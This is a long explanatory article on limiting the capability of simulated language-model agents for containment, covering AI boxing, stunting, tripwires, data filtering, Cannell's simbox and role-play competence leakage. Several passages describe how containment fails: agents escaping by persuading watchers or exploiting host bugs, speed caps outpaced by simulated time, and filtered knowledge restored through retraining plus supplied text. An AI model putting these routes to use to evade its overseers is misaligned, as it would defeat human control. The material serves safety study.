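# Limiting the Intelligence of Simulated Agents: Containment and the Cost to Realism

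## What simulated agents and capability caps are

A simulated agent is a decision-making program that perceives and acts within a simulated environment, a computer-run world with its own rules. Video game characters have fit this description for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulated agents on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from huge quantities of text. These agents can plan, hold conversations, remember past events and sometimes write code. A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what an agent knows, how well it reasons or what it can do. The people who run a simulation may impose one to prevent agents from affecting anything outside it, or to make them resemble the people they represent.

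Suppose a hypothetical town has 1,000 simulated agents and runs for 100 simulated years. The inhabitants work, trade, quarrel and teach their children. Before the simulation starts, its operators must decide how intelligent any inhabitant may be, such as whether to cap everyone at the ability of an average adult, whether to allow a physicist, and whether anyone should understand computers. *Agentopia* (2026) is a close real counterpart, in which 100 agents pursue careers and friendships over 10 simulated years. The hypothetical town is 100 times larger in agent-years.

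### The world, its inhabitants and the machine underneath

The environment, the agents and the host system are easy to confuse. The host system is the hardware, software and AI models that run the other two. For example, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) models a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. Its environment consists of a street map, 762 registered businesses, a clock that advances an hour at a time and a ledger that accounts for every rupee. The agents are 100 residents, each with a wallet, a memory, a field of view of 80 metres and a list of 19 possible actions, such as buying food or setting a price. The host system consists of the servers and a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which produces all of the residents' decisions.

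When Regmi and colleagues replaced that model with another and kept the town's rules and starting conditions the same, every outcome they measured changed, but deleting the residents' memories changed none of them detectably. With a further model, each run halted within four simulated hours because the model gave duplicate labels to its actions and the server rejected them. That fault was entirely in the host, where no resident could have perceived it. The host can also be made smaller while keeping much of the design. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) moved the Agentopia framework from a model with 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 8 billion on a single consumer graphics card, but with the population cut to five.

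A capability cap limits the simulated agents without changing the rules of the simulated town. It doesn't necessarily weaken the host, which matters because the host has the network connection and the software bugs. Operators can create an unintelligent shopkeeper by running the character on a weak model or by having a strong model play the part, but the second method leaves a strong model on the host.

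### What a cap is for, and what it is not

Containment means keeping an agent from having effects outside its environment that its operators did not authorise. An escape is any such effect, whether it comes about through software or through people. A simulated resident who talks a watching researcher into loosening a setting has therefore escaped, even if no code has been copied elsewhere. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) asks how to build a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad ability at or above the human level) when nobody knows its motives or its strength. The dangers it considers include systems that copy themselves online and systems that persuade their developers to do something dangerous. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats containment as a tool for testing and development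 and says it cannot be a long-term answer to AI safety.

Operators also care about fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches what it stands for on the measures its purpose requires. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of their simulated residents a cash windfall and found that they spent 3–4% of it, while human households typically spend 20–50%. A ministry could not use that town to forecast the effect of a cash grant, but the discrepancy would hardly matter to a game studio.

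Caps are one of several safety measures, and the one most often mistaken for a cap is isolation, which limits the channels between the environment and everything else. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to keep them apart. He defines intelligence as how often a system's ranked guesses survive testing when its knowledge and computing budget stay fixed. Knowledge is what the system can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it has both the permission and the means to carry out. He scores each from 0 to 1 and sketches an agent's real-world impact as

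IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K knowledge and C control. Apply this to the town, with C standing for control over the world outside. If the operators bring C to zero, all three terms vanish, however brilliant the residents are. If they bring I to zero and leave the rest alone, KC + C remains: a dim resident with a working set of instructions and an open network port can still do harm. A cap in the sense used here lowers I or K, and isolation lowers C.

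Luuk concludes that restricting control and knowledge does more for safety than restricting intelligence. His formula is schematic and supported by plausibility arguments, so it cannot show how much a given cap improves safety. It is still a reason not to rely on an intelligence cap alone. But C never quite reaches zero in a town that people watch and learn from. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he held that any interaction with a human compromises the isolation. A cap on intelligence is meant to reduce the risk that remains when isolation is incomplete.

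Aligning an agent's goals changes what it wants, so an aligned resident has no wish to leave the town even if it can, whereas a capped resident may want to leave but be unable to. Switching the town off works only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices in time. Bostrom discussed automatic versions of this switch, called tripwires. One kind regularly tests an AI and shuts the project down when a new skill appears or a score nears some limit, which would be a natural way to enforce a cap.

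### Why run such a town

Forecasting human behaviour is already a business. In August 2026 Latent Space, a technology publication, described the company Simile as running tens of millions of simulations for clients such as the pharmacy chain CVS, with 85–99% accuracy against human focus groups. Focus groups are a proxy for what customers later do, so agreement with them doesn't show whether the simulations or the focus groups predict sales.

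Others build towns to test AI models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of one town for 15 days, with identical roles and starting rules. Each of four towns used one company's model for all its residents, and the fifth used a mixture. The results ranged from stable, deliberative government to the collapse of the whole population, although some of that spread may be luck because each population was run only once. The set-up also shows that isolation and limits on action are independent safety measures. The town was not isolated, since residents had live news, weather and some internet access. Yet the software enforced limits on action that residents could not argue their way around. For example, a resident could not vote unless it was standing in the town hall.

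A third use is invention, and the clearest current case is Station, a simulated scientific community. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Station's six agents the research questions of three published machine-learning papers, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, a system in which one lead agent assigns the work. On two further questions, the agents reached some results that closely matched what human researchers published after the models' training data ended. Du and Chung isolated the agents and withheld particular facts, but did not cap their reasoning because they wanted the agents to reason.

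Entertainment, or a world that people might one day live in with simulated residents, is the least documented of the four. *Virtual Community* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an open world that is based on real places and shared by humans and robots. It is a platform for researching how the two might live together, rather than a game or a place to live.

### From mailing lists to language models

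The argument began in October 1999, well before anyone could build such a town. Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, debated whether an AI that grew up entirely inside a virtual world would ever suspect that it had. In *RE: Preventing AI Breakout*, Billy Brown (1999) argued that no computer could run a world from the basic laws of physics, so the builders would have to simplify, and an AI that learned its science from a simplified world would be of little help with problems in the real one. He also doubted that the plan was secure. He thought it might be feasible to hold a human attacker or a "low-end AI", but expected anything even moderately superhuman to break out easily. Ten years later the philosopher David Chalmers gave the plan its best-known form, the "leakproof singularity", in a talk summarised in *The Leakproof Singularity and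 Simulation* (Wood, 2009). Chalmers developed the idea in print in 2010. Jacob Cannell, writing online, proposed using simulated worlds to raise and test whole communities of AIs.

Bostrom's 2014 book called the deliberate weakening of an AI "stunting", and the containment papers followed in 2016 and 2017. All of this work concerned machines that did not yet exist. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents into a virtual village, Smallville. After a user suggested a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on invitations and turned up. Project Sid followed in 2024 with much larger populations inside the video game Minecraft, in runs of about four hours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth from Smallville to societies of a million agents. People who build these simulations now have to choose how intelligent the agents should be, though they most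 often do so for reasons of cost or realism.

### Stunting and the two thresholds

Bostrom's account of stunting is still the natural starting point for thinking about caps. He was writing about a single superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human beings in nearly all cognitive tasks, and he considered hampering it with slow hardware, a small memory, or limited data. For example, an AI might receive only facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom doubted that restricting data would work, because data that looks narrow to its compilers may imply facts about many other subjects or bear on other fields in ways they do not understand, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out a good deal by reflection alone.

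A dilemma underlies these doubts. An AI stunted too much becomes, as IEET puts Bostrom's point, another "dumb" piece of software, but one stunted too little overcomes the handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, adds the worry that limiting an AI only gains time, because somebody less careful will eventually build one without the limits. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since even a limited AI might help bring about a more stable situation.

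The dilemma depends on two thresholds. The containment threshold, X, is the capability above which an agent is likely to escape from a given environment. The purpose threshold, Y, is the least capability the agents need for the simulation to serve its purpose. A cap makes sense when it can be set at or above Y but no higher than X. If Y is higher than X, no cap can make the simulation both safe and useful. When the town is a game, Y is low, because the residents need only gossip convincingly and remember a customer's face. If the same town has to produce medicines that no human chemist has managed to make, Y is probably above human ability, where Brown expected virtual worlds to stop containing agents.

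X depends on the environment as much as on the agent. A resident of a simulated town who could do nothing outside it while it was sealed might do a great deal if the town had a web browser. Realism may matter too. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) advises more caution with agents trained in more realistic simulators, presumably because what they learn there also works outside.

Capability also covers many skills, which may not be separable. In the discussion under the reading-group guide, one participant proposed forbidding subjects such as computers, chip design and programming languages, so that an AI could become good at everything else without knowing how to escape. Another replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the ban on programming might be impossible to maintain. If the first participant is right, the town's operators could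 raise Y's skills while holding down X's, but if the second is right, the two would rise together.

The operators know neither threshold when they start. They can find Y by running the town and checking whether the results are useful, but finding X the same way would require letting an agent escape.

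## Ways of limiting an agent and how well they hold

Operators who cannot locate the containment threshold must still choose what to limit. They can slow an agent down, shrink its memory, weaken its reasoning, give it human biases, withhold knowledge from it, or make its world too limited to support a stronger mind. Each method has gaps, and some become less effective as AI improves, even if the limit itself stays the same.

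### Measuring a cap against the brain

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes engineering limits, based on the human brain, to keep an AGI at or below the level of an average person. "Artificial stupidity" means deliberately limiting a machine so that it matches human performance. Programmers had long done this for other reasons. Game designers made enemies miss their first shot so that players learned where an attack was coming from without being hurt, and Google gave its telephone assistant Duplex an "uh" to make it sound human.

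They assumed about 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each and one bit per synapse, and put the brain's storage capacity between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bits. For computation, they used Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second. They also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate as 100 million instructions a second, apparently a slip for 100 million MIPS, which is a million times more. They noted that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second.

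People also have limits that these totals don't show. They hold about seven items in working memory and take up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. They also take longer to choose among more options. Under Hick's law, decision time grows linearly with the entropy of the options, which is log₂ n bits for n equally likely ones. For a shopper choosing among equally attractive stalls, the entropy is 1 bit with two stalls and 3 bits with eight, so the part of the delay due to choosing is three times as long with eight.

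Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed ceilings far below the brain's estimated capacity. They called more than 10 GB of storage unsafe, because an AGI could then keep a copy of Wikipedia and so have direct access to all human knowledge. They thought 10⁷ bits might be enough for general intelligence, and cited Turing's 1950 paper in support. But Turing mentioned 10⁷ bits only as a capacity practicable with the techniques of the time, and estimated that playing the imitation game well would need up to about 10⁹. They also proposed that working memory hold two or three pointers into the long-term store, and that artificial delays slow the agent's perception and choices. They rejected a brain-like clock of about 10 ticks a second, because the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a great deal in parallel.

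The paper uses "Gb" for bits in one place and bytes in another. Its comparison with Wikipedia, which it puts at 12 GB compressed, makes sense only if the ceiling is in bytes. In bits, the ceiling would be 1.25 GB. The same confusion inflates its estimate of the cost of enough disk space to match a brain's storage. At the quoted 5 cents a gigabyte, 10¹⁵ bits cost about $6,250 rather than $50,000.

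Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit a larger difficulty, which is that an AI on limited hardware could think at human speed and still think much better than any human. Evolution may not have given the brain the best possible algorithms, so a better-designed mind might do more with fewer operations. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, a speed cap would keep a chemist from doing ten years of work in an afternoon, but the chemist could still notice, at an ordinary pace, something that every human chemist has missed.

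Simulated time weakens speed caps further. If the operators run the town's 100 years in one month, a resident who thinks at human pace by the town's clock thinks 1,200 times faster than the staff watching. A speed cap meant for safety therefore has to be measured against time outside the simulation.

Limits on memory have a similar gap. A short working memory makes it hard to keep a long plan in mind, but people can hold only about seven items and still build cathedrals, because they write things down. A resident who can keep a diary or tell a neighbour can store information outside the capped memory. Memory may also matter less than it seems to, since Regmi and colleagues deleted their residents' memories with no detectable effect.

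### The 10 GB ceiling in 2026

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 4 GB, so two copies would fit under the 2018 ceiling. A model of this size already runs a five-person version of Agentopia on a home graphics card.

Models in this class reason well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. If that lag still holds, the best of them in December 2026 roughly match the leading models of late 2025. Many consumer cards have more than 10 GB of memory, so an 8-billion-parameter model is probably somewhat further behind. Even so, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model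 of 2026 as matching a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on reasoning tasks.

Unlike reasoning ability, factual knowledge doesn't seem to have improved in newer models of the same size. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity about facts that a model can't work out and must have stored, such as the year a particular museum opened. Earlier research had found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. If better training let models store more facts, newer models should beat older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend in reasoning ability predicted a rise of 0.0129.

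At those rates an 8-billion-parameter model holds at most 2 to 4 GB of facts. Li cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. A storage ceiling therefore limits remembered knowledge, and probably will continue to, but it is a poor limit on reasoning. Trazzi and Yampolskiy worried mostly about knowledge, which their 10 GB ceiling doesn't fully limit, because a 4 GB model leaves room for 6 GB of reference files, or half of their compressed Wikipedia.

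### How resource caps drift

Any cap on money, parameters or operations assumes that the same resources will always produce the same level of ability, but that level has been rising quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

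Suppose the town's operators allow $1,000 of computing a day, and that this buys exactly as much ability as they consider safe. To hold ability still, they have to cut the budget to

1,000 / 13ᵗ

dollars after t years. That is $77 after one year and about $6 after two, a 169-fold cut. If they leave the budget alone, then after two years it buys what would have cost $169,000 a day at the start.

The rate is uncertain, and single cases can be far from the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA in January 2025 at 30 cents a question. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's account of the study, *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, gives a price of $0.0004 a question for the model that matched o3 about 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with 47-fold at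 the average rate. The newspaper also reports that the decline slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall lower, at 5- to 10-fold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed budget would become badly out of date.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | $1,000 cap after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman, average | $77 | $6 |
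| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, upper figure | $100 | $10 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower figure | $200 | $40 |
| 4.7-fold | 32% a quarter, from Yeniçağ | $214 | $46 |

Some of the apparent fall may come from tuning models to the tests. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, a Spanish report on the same study, repeats Epoch's warning that laboratories can raise a model's scores on particular benchmarks without improving it equally on real tasks. In that case, a budget cap would weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

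Limiting a model's size doesn't avoid the problem. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. Li, citing a 2025 version of the work, gives 3.5 months, or about 11-fold a year. At the faster rate, a cap of 8 billion parameters would have to shrink to about 650 million after one year and 52 million after two to keep reasoning ability constant. The trend isn't reliable for models that small, but the cap would clearly have to keep shrinking.

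Operations per second are also an unsteady measure of how much computing is available to agents, because they leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The cap does not drift if a town runs on one fixed set of weights for its whole history. But if the operators upgrade the model, the new one can meet the old budget and still be far more capable. They can guard against this by defining the cap as a test score and running the test before every upgrade, though this protection depends on the test covering the skills that matter for escape.

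### Weaker reasoning and built-in biases

Limiting hardware does not limit the quality of an agent's thought, so operators have to limit quality directly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that software can do this but do not say how. The methods available for language-model agents are crude. Operators can choose a smaller model or restrict how much reasoning it writes out before answering. Either change should make long chains of reasoning less reliable, but neither holds the agent to a chosen level of ability. A model that does worse than an average adult overall can still be far better at one skill, such as arithmetic or finding faults in code, and one such skill may be enough for an escape. Operators can also tell a strong model to act less able, but its ability remains on the host system.

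The most specific software limits in the 2018 paper are human biases. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 that might make an AGI safer. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would spoil its plans for a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual purpose, would keep it from hacking. Confirmation bias would strengthen its belief that helping humans is worthwhile, and the bandwagon effect would lead it to adopt its group's values.

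The paper reports no experiment on any of these biases, and several could just as easily undermine containment. Confirmation bias strengthens whatever an agent already believes, including a belief that its operators are enemies. A resident of a simulated town would absorb values mostly from other residents rather than the operators. The planning fallacy has not prevented some human conspirators from succeeding. Functional fixedness looks the most useful for containment, because exploiting a software bug means using something in a way its maker didn't intend, but it would also make an agent a poor inventor. Trazzi and Yampolskiy advise caution because biases can produce irrational behaviour.

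Copying human limits exactly would avoid this guesswork, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that nobody can fully specify those limits without, in effect, solving human-level AI. They call Turing's test "AI-complete" because an interrogator can pose any problem that humanity as a whole can solve, so a machine that passes in general can solve them all. A task is "AI-hard" if a solution to it would yield, with modest extra computation, a solution to an AI-complete problem. A full specification of human cognitive limits would give the questions a person can answer in a given time and the answers, right or wrong, that the person would probably give. A simple program could look up those answers and pass Turing's test. Writing the specification is therefore AI-hard, which means it is at least as hard as building a machine that passes.

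The step from specification to machine is sound, because a complete account of what people would say is already a simulation of people. The claim about Turing's test is weaker, because a convincing imitation of one ordinary person ought to fail at problems that only a few specialists can solve. Passing the test therefore doesn't require all of humanity's abilities. Even with that correction, writing the specification would be about as hard as building a machine equal to one person.

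The argument has less force against caps meant for safety, because a ceiling requires much less than a full specification. Operators can forbid residents from factoring 50-digit numbers without knowing which sums a tired grocer gets wrong. The argument matters more when the purpose is fidelity, because residents then have to fail at the same things as people, and about as often.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also concede that their scheme depends on AGI first being reached through brain-like neural networks, that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits, and that the design offers no path to a safe superintelligence. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) nevertheless treated artificial stupidity as one of two rival long-term approaches to AI safety. The 2018 proposals seem a weak basis for such an approach.

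### Scarcity inside the world

Operators can also build the limit into the simulated world. In *Boxing an AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tailcalled (2015) suggested placing an AI in a game and never telling it that anything exists outside. When a commenter objected that an AI might build itself better hardware, tailcalled proposed making processors in the game require "unobtainium", which would be very scarce in that world, so the AI could never upgrade beyond what the host can run.

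Another participant replied that a hard limit on a universe's total processing power is itself evidence of a box. tailcalled accepted the point, but thought its strength depended on what the AI expected an unsimulated universe to look like. That seems right, because an AI that has never known any other physics has no particular reason to find the limit suspicious.

How well this cap works depends on where the agent's thinking takes place. In recent simulated towns populated by language models, the residents' thinking runs on the host computer, outside the town's physics. Making processors scarce in the town would deny residents computers to use, but it would not make them less intelligent. A commenter's proposal in the same discussion avoids this problem by building the AI inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, so that its mind would consist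 of the same cells as its world. If the AI began to improve itself, the host would take longer to compute each step of the world. The operators would see the whole world slow down and have time to switch it off, without the AI noticing the slowdown.

Another commenter objected that the approach wouldn't be useful, because boards big enough for anything interesting would take far too much computing power to run, and an agent in such alien surroundings would reveal little about how an agent in the real world would behave.

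### Cannell's simbox

The most complete design for a knowledge cap is the "simbox" (simulation sandbox) in Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). It is meant to test which designs for an artificial mind produce agents that are both capable and altruistic, before any such mind learns from the real world.

The builders first choose a historical or fantasy setting with little technology, and they leave out words and ideas, such as "computation" and "simulation", that would let an inhabitant suspect the world is simulated. Magic takes the place of technology. It gives agents a hard intellectual puzzle that they have practical reasons to solve, and it can stand in for a whole series of inventions that build on one another, up to equivalents of nuclear weapons. The builders also write the world's religions. Cannell wants belief systems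 without moral judgement after death, because an agent that expects to be judged has a selfish reason to behave well, which would spoil the test.

The agents start with no earlier training and learn everything they know from the simulation. Their senses develop to fit its physics, so an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to believe in our world than we have to believe in one with four spatial dimensions. Many agents grow up together, cooperating and competing to survive.

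Human judges watch from outside, score how the agents treat each other, and can inspect the agents' thoughts. Information generally flows outwards only, so the agents never learn that anyone is judging them, and the scores don't feed back into their training. If a design offers little benefit for its risk, the operators take out almost nothing beyond the score. They transfer a whole mind out only when the expected benefit is large compared with the danger.

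The final test comes when one agent has gained great power over its world. It can either give up its own life to bring all the others back, or rule permanently at their expense. Cannell estimates that the scheme could require as little as one extra training run, because developers have to test many designs anyway and only the final design would need to learn from the real world.

This cap is meant to keep an agent from forming the idea of escape, without limiting how well its mind is built. Cannell argues that it is safe because training data limits what any mind can do, so even a genius would achieve little in an ancient village. But in a footnote, he allows that a superintelligence with enormous computing power might infer the rough shape of the outer world from a single lifetime of observations, though he thinks it would need about as much computing as a whole civilisation and would hardly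 go unnoticed. He also says that a moderately superhuman agent that had absorbed much of the internet could be hard to contain, and that nobody should try.

The last point rules out most agents that people now put into simulated towns, because they run on language models trained on internet text. A model playing a medieval miller can still use the word "computation". Cannell expected a different route to AGI and doubted that transformers, the design behind today's language models, would get there in their 2022 form. Language models have since become the standard choice for simulated agents, so using a simbox would now mean giving up the most capable agents available and training new ones from scratch. A model trained only on old texts comes closer to meeting the requirement, but its knowledge still comes from our world.

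Outside information could also reach the agents in two ways that the design's builders would have to guard against. In the simplest version, a text adventure, a language model describes the world to the agents. That model contains information about computers that the agents may lack, and a stray phrase in a description could reveal it. Cannell also suggests that people might enter the world as avatars to guide the agents' early training, and anything they say could carry outside information too.

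### Withholding knowledge from real models

Nobody has tested a full simbox with human-level agents, but researchers have tested its central assumption on a smaller scale by removing a subject from a language model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter used a list of suspicious terms. The strict version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which judged whether the content was a concern.

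The cap held well. On questions without answer choices to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance on the missing biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in other areas. They then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The cap lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

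The researchers then supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, blocked these answers. But every defence they tried, including circuit breaking, failed when they combined retraining with supplying the abstract.

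In a simulated town, this means that residents stay ignorant only while they are isolated from the missing knowledge. A resident who knows nothing about computers is harmless in that respect until it learns about them from a visitor, a news feed or a well-stocked library. The residents of Emergence World had live news and some internet access, so a filtered model would have provided little protection.

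Planting falsehoods did not work any better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on incorrect biology, expecting this to deepen their ignorance. Instead, it often raised their scores on questions about real biology, possibly because even false biology taught them the subject's vocabulary and helped them guess. Builders who want residents to hold a false theory of their own world will probably run into similar problems.

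Filtering is also limited in what it can remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. By that reasoning, operators could remove most of what a model knows about network security. They would find it much harder to remove persuasion, which an agent would need to escape through people, because it appears in nearly every novel, advertisement and argument.

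Filtering works better when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to try to remove medicine while keeping biology. One reason for filtering tokens was that GPT-2, an early language model, had learned basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects, and the effect of filtering grew with model size.

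That result bears on the old dispute over whether an AI could become good at everything except the subjects that would help it escape. Medicine and biology are closely related, yet they could be separated fairly cleanly. Programming is harder to separate because it overlaps with logic and planning, and neither study attempted it. Both also used small models by current standards.

In practice, the main difficulty is sorting the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was harmless. The alternative it discusses is to steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training and then delete those weights. Earlier work found that this can succeed even when only half of the harmful examples are labeled.

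Commercial developers have so far attempted less filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. A model like that would put almost no limit on what the agents in a simulated town know.

Capable agents can work out for themselves what even a perfect filter removes from their reading, as Station's agents did when they recovered most of the findings that Du and Chung had withheld. Those agents had a head start because their models already knew a great deal about machine learning. Residents who began with no knowledge would need much longer, but the town's operators plan to give them 100 years.

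## A limited character played by an unlimited model

Filtering changes a model before it enters the town. Most operators take the easier approach of telling a capable language model to play a limited character. The model itself does not have the character's limits.

### How a model plays a resident

To simulate a baker in the hypothetical town, the operators write a profile with the baker's age, family, schooling and habits. At each step, the town's software combines this profile with what has just happened nearby and any relevant stored memories to make a prompt, the text the model receives. The model replies with a plan for the day or a single action, such as opening the shop. The software checks that the action is possible, updates the town and saves a note to the baker's memory. Then it sends a different prompt to the same model, which now plays the baker's neighbour.

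Describing the baker in the profile as ignorant of chemistry doesn't remove the knowledge of chemistry in the model's weights. The prompt may also contain things the baker shouldn't know, because the software often passes the model a record of the whole scene, with notes on who could see or hear each event.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters keep to such notes. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin with a different object and place. The score was the share of replies that revealed the scene's own secret minus the share that named the twin's, which cancelled out lucky guesses. A model that only guessed would score 0 points, and one that always revealed the secret would score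 100.

Eleven open models averaged 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Misreading the scene explains little of this. When Zhang asked the models, out of character, whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, and the score was still 68 on the scenes answered correctly. The secrets also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object from one to the other shifted their choices by 49–63 points.

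Five of six commercial models scored 9 points or less in the main tests, so a model can keep a character within its limits. But success depended on details that few operators would think to check. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, from 0 to 62 points, and changing four features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21. The reliable fix was to give the model only what the character could observe. The town's operators can withhold an overheard conversation this way, but not the chemistry, because it isn't in the prompt.

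### Three reasons for a wrong answer

If the baker gets a chemistry question wrong, the model may also be unable to answer it, like the filtered models that did no better than chance on questions about biology missing from their training data.

The model may also withhold an answer it has. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small open reasoning models 1,568 four-option exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and assigned them roles from kindergartener to university teacher. Prompting one of them, a Gemma model, to reply "idk" to anything beyond its role cut its accuracy on such questions from 84% to 37%. Its weights had not changed, so deleting the instruction would restore its accuracy to 84%.

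The model may also use its own intelligence to work out what a less able person would say. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) applies this to simulated pupils, with a system that describes the pupil in the third person, updates an estimate of the pupil's state at each step and predicts the next answer. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms will say that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7. To predict that reliably, the model has to understand the mistake, which the pupil doesn't. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes adding a supervisor model that estimates how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact. If 30% of bakers could explain why dough rises, the supervisor would accept a correct explanation from a simulated baker about three times in ten, and otherwise have the first model try again without it.

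An observer inside the town sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, but only a missing ability limits the host.

A model told only what role to play often correctly answers questions that its character should get wrong. In Sarapat and colleagues' tests, models given only a role still correctly answered 81–90% of the questions above that role's level. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this competence leakage. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), five models playing Norwegian fifth-graders scored 96–97% on a reading test on which real pupils scored 69%. *HACHIMI-II* attributes the problem to training that rewards correct and helpful answers, which leads a model to fill the gaps in the pupil's knowledge with its own.

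Stricter prompts helped some models and not others. OLMo, the third model Sarapat and colleagues tested, stayed at 79–82% on above-role questions whatever the instructions said. When the researchers also began the model's reply for it with a reminder of its role, its score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, but its accuracy on questions within its role also fell, from 88% to 51%. A simulated schoolteacher limited this way would often get wrong the arithmetic that a schoolteacher is supposed to know.

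### The simulator view

The best-known account of how a model relates to its characters is *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022). A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous range of texts. To do that well, it has to be able to continue the writing of a physicist, a liar or a child. janus therefore called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics and the simulacra to the things that obey them. Chalmers had already likened GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

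On this view, a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". It can play a fool, but it can't play a chemist more skilled than the model itself. Limiting the model's abilities therefore limits every resident of the town, but the model keeps its full abilities when only a resident is limited. Bereska and Gavves (2023) add in *Taming Simulators* that a sufficiently capable character may be dangerous even when the model behind it has no goals.

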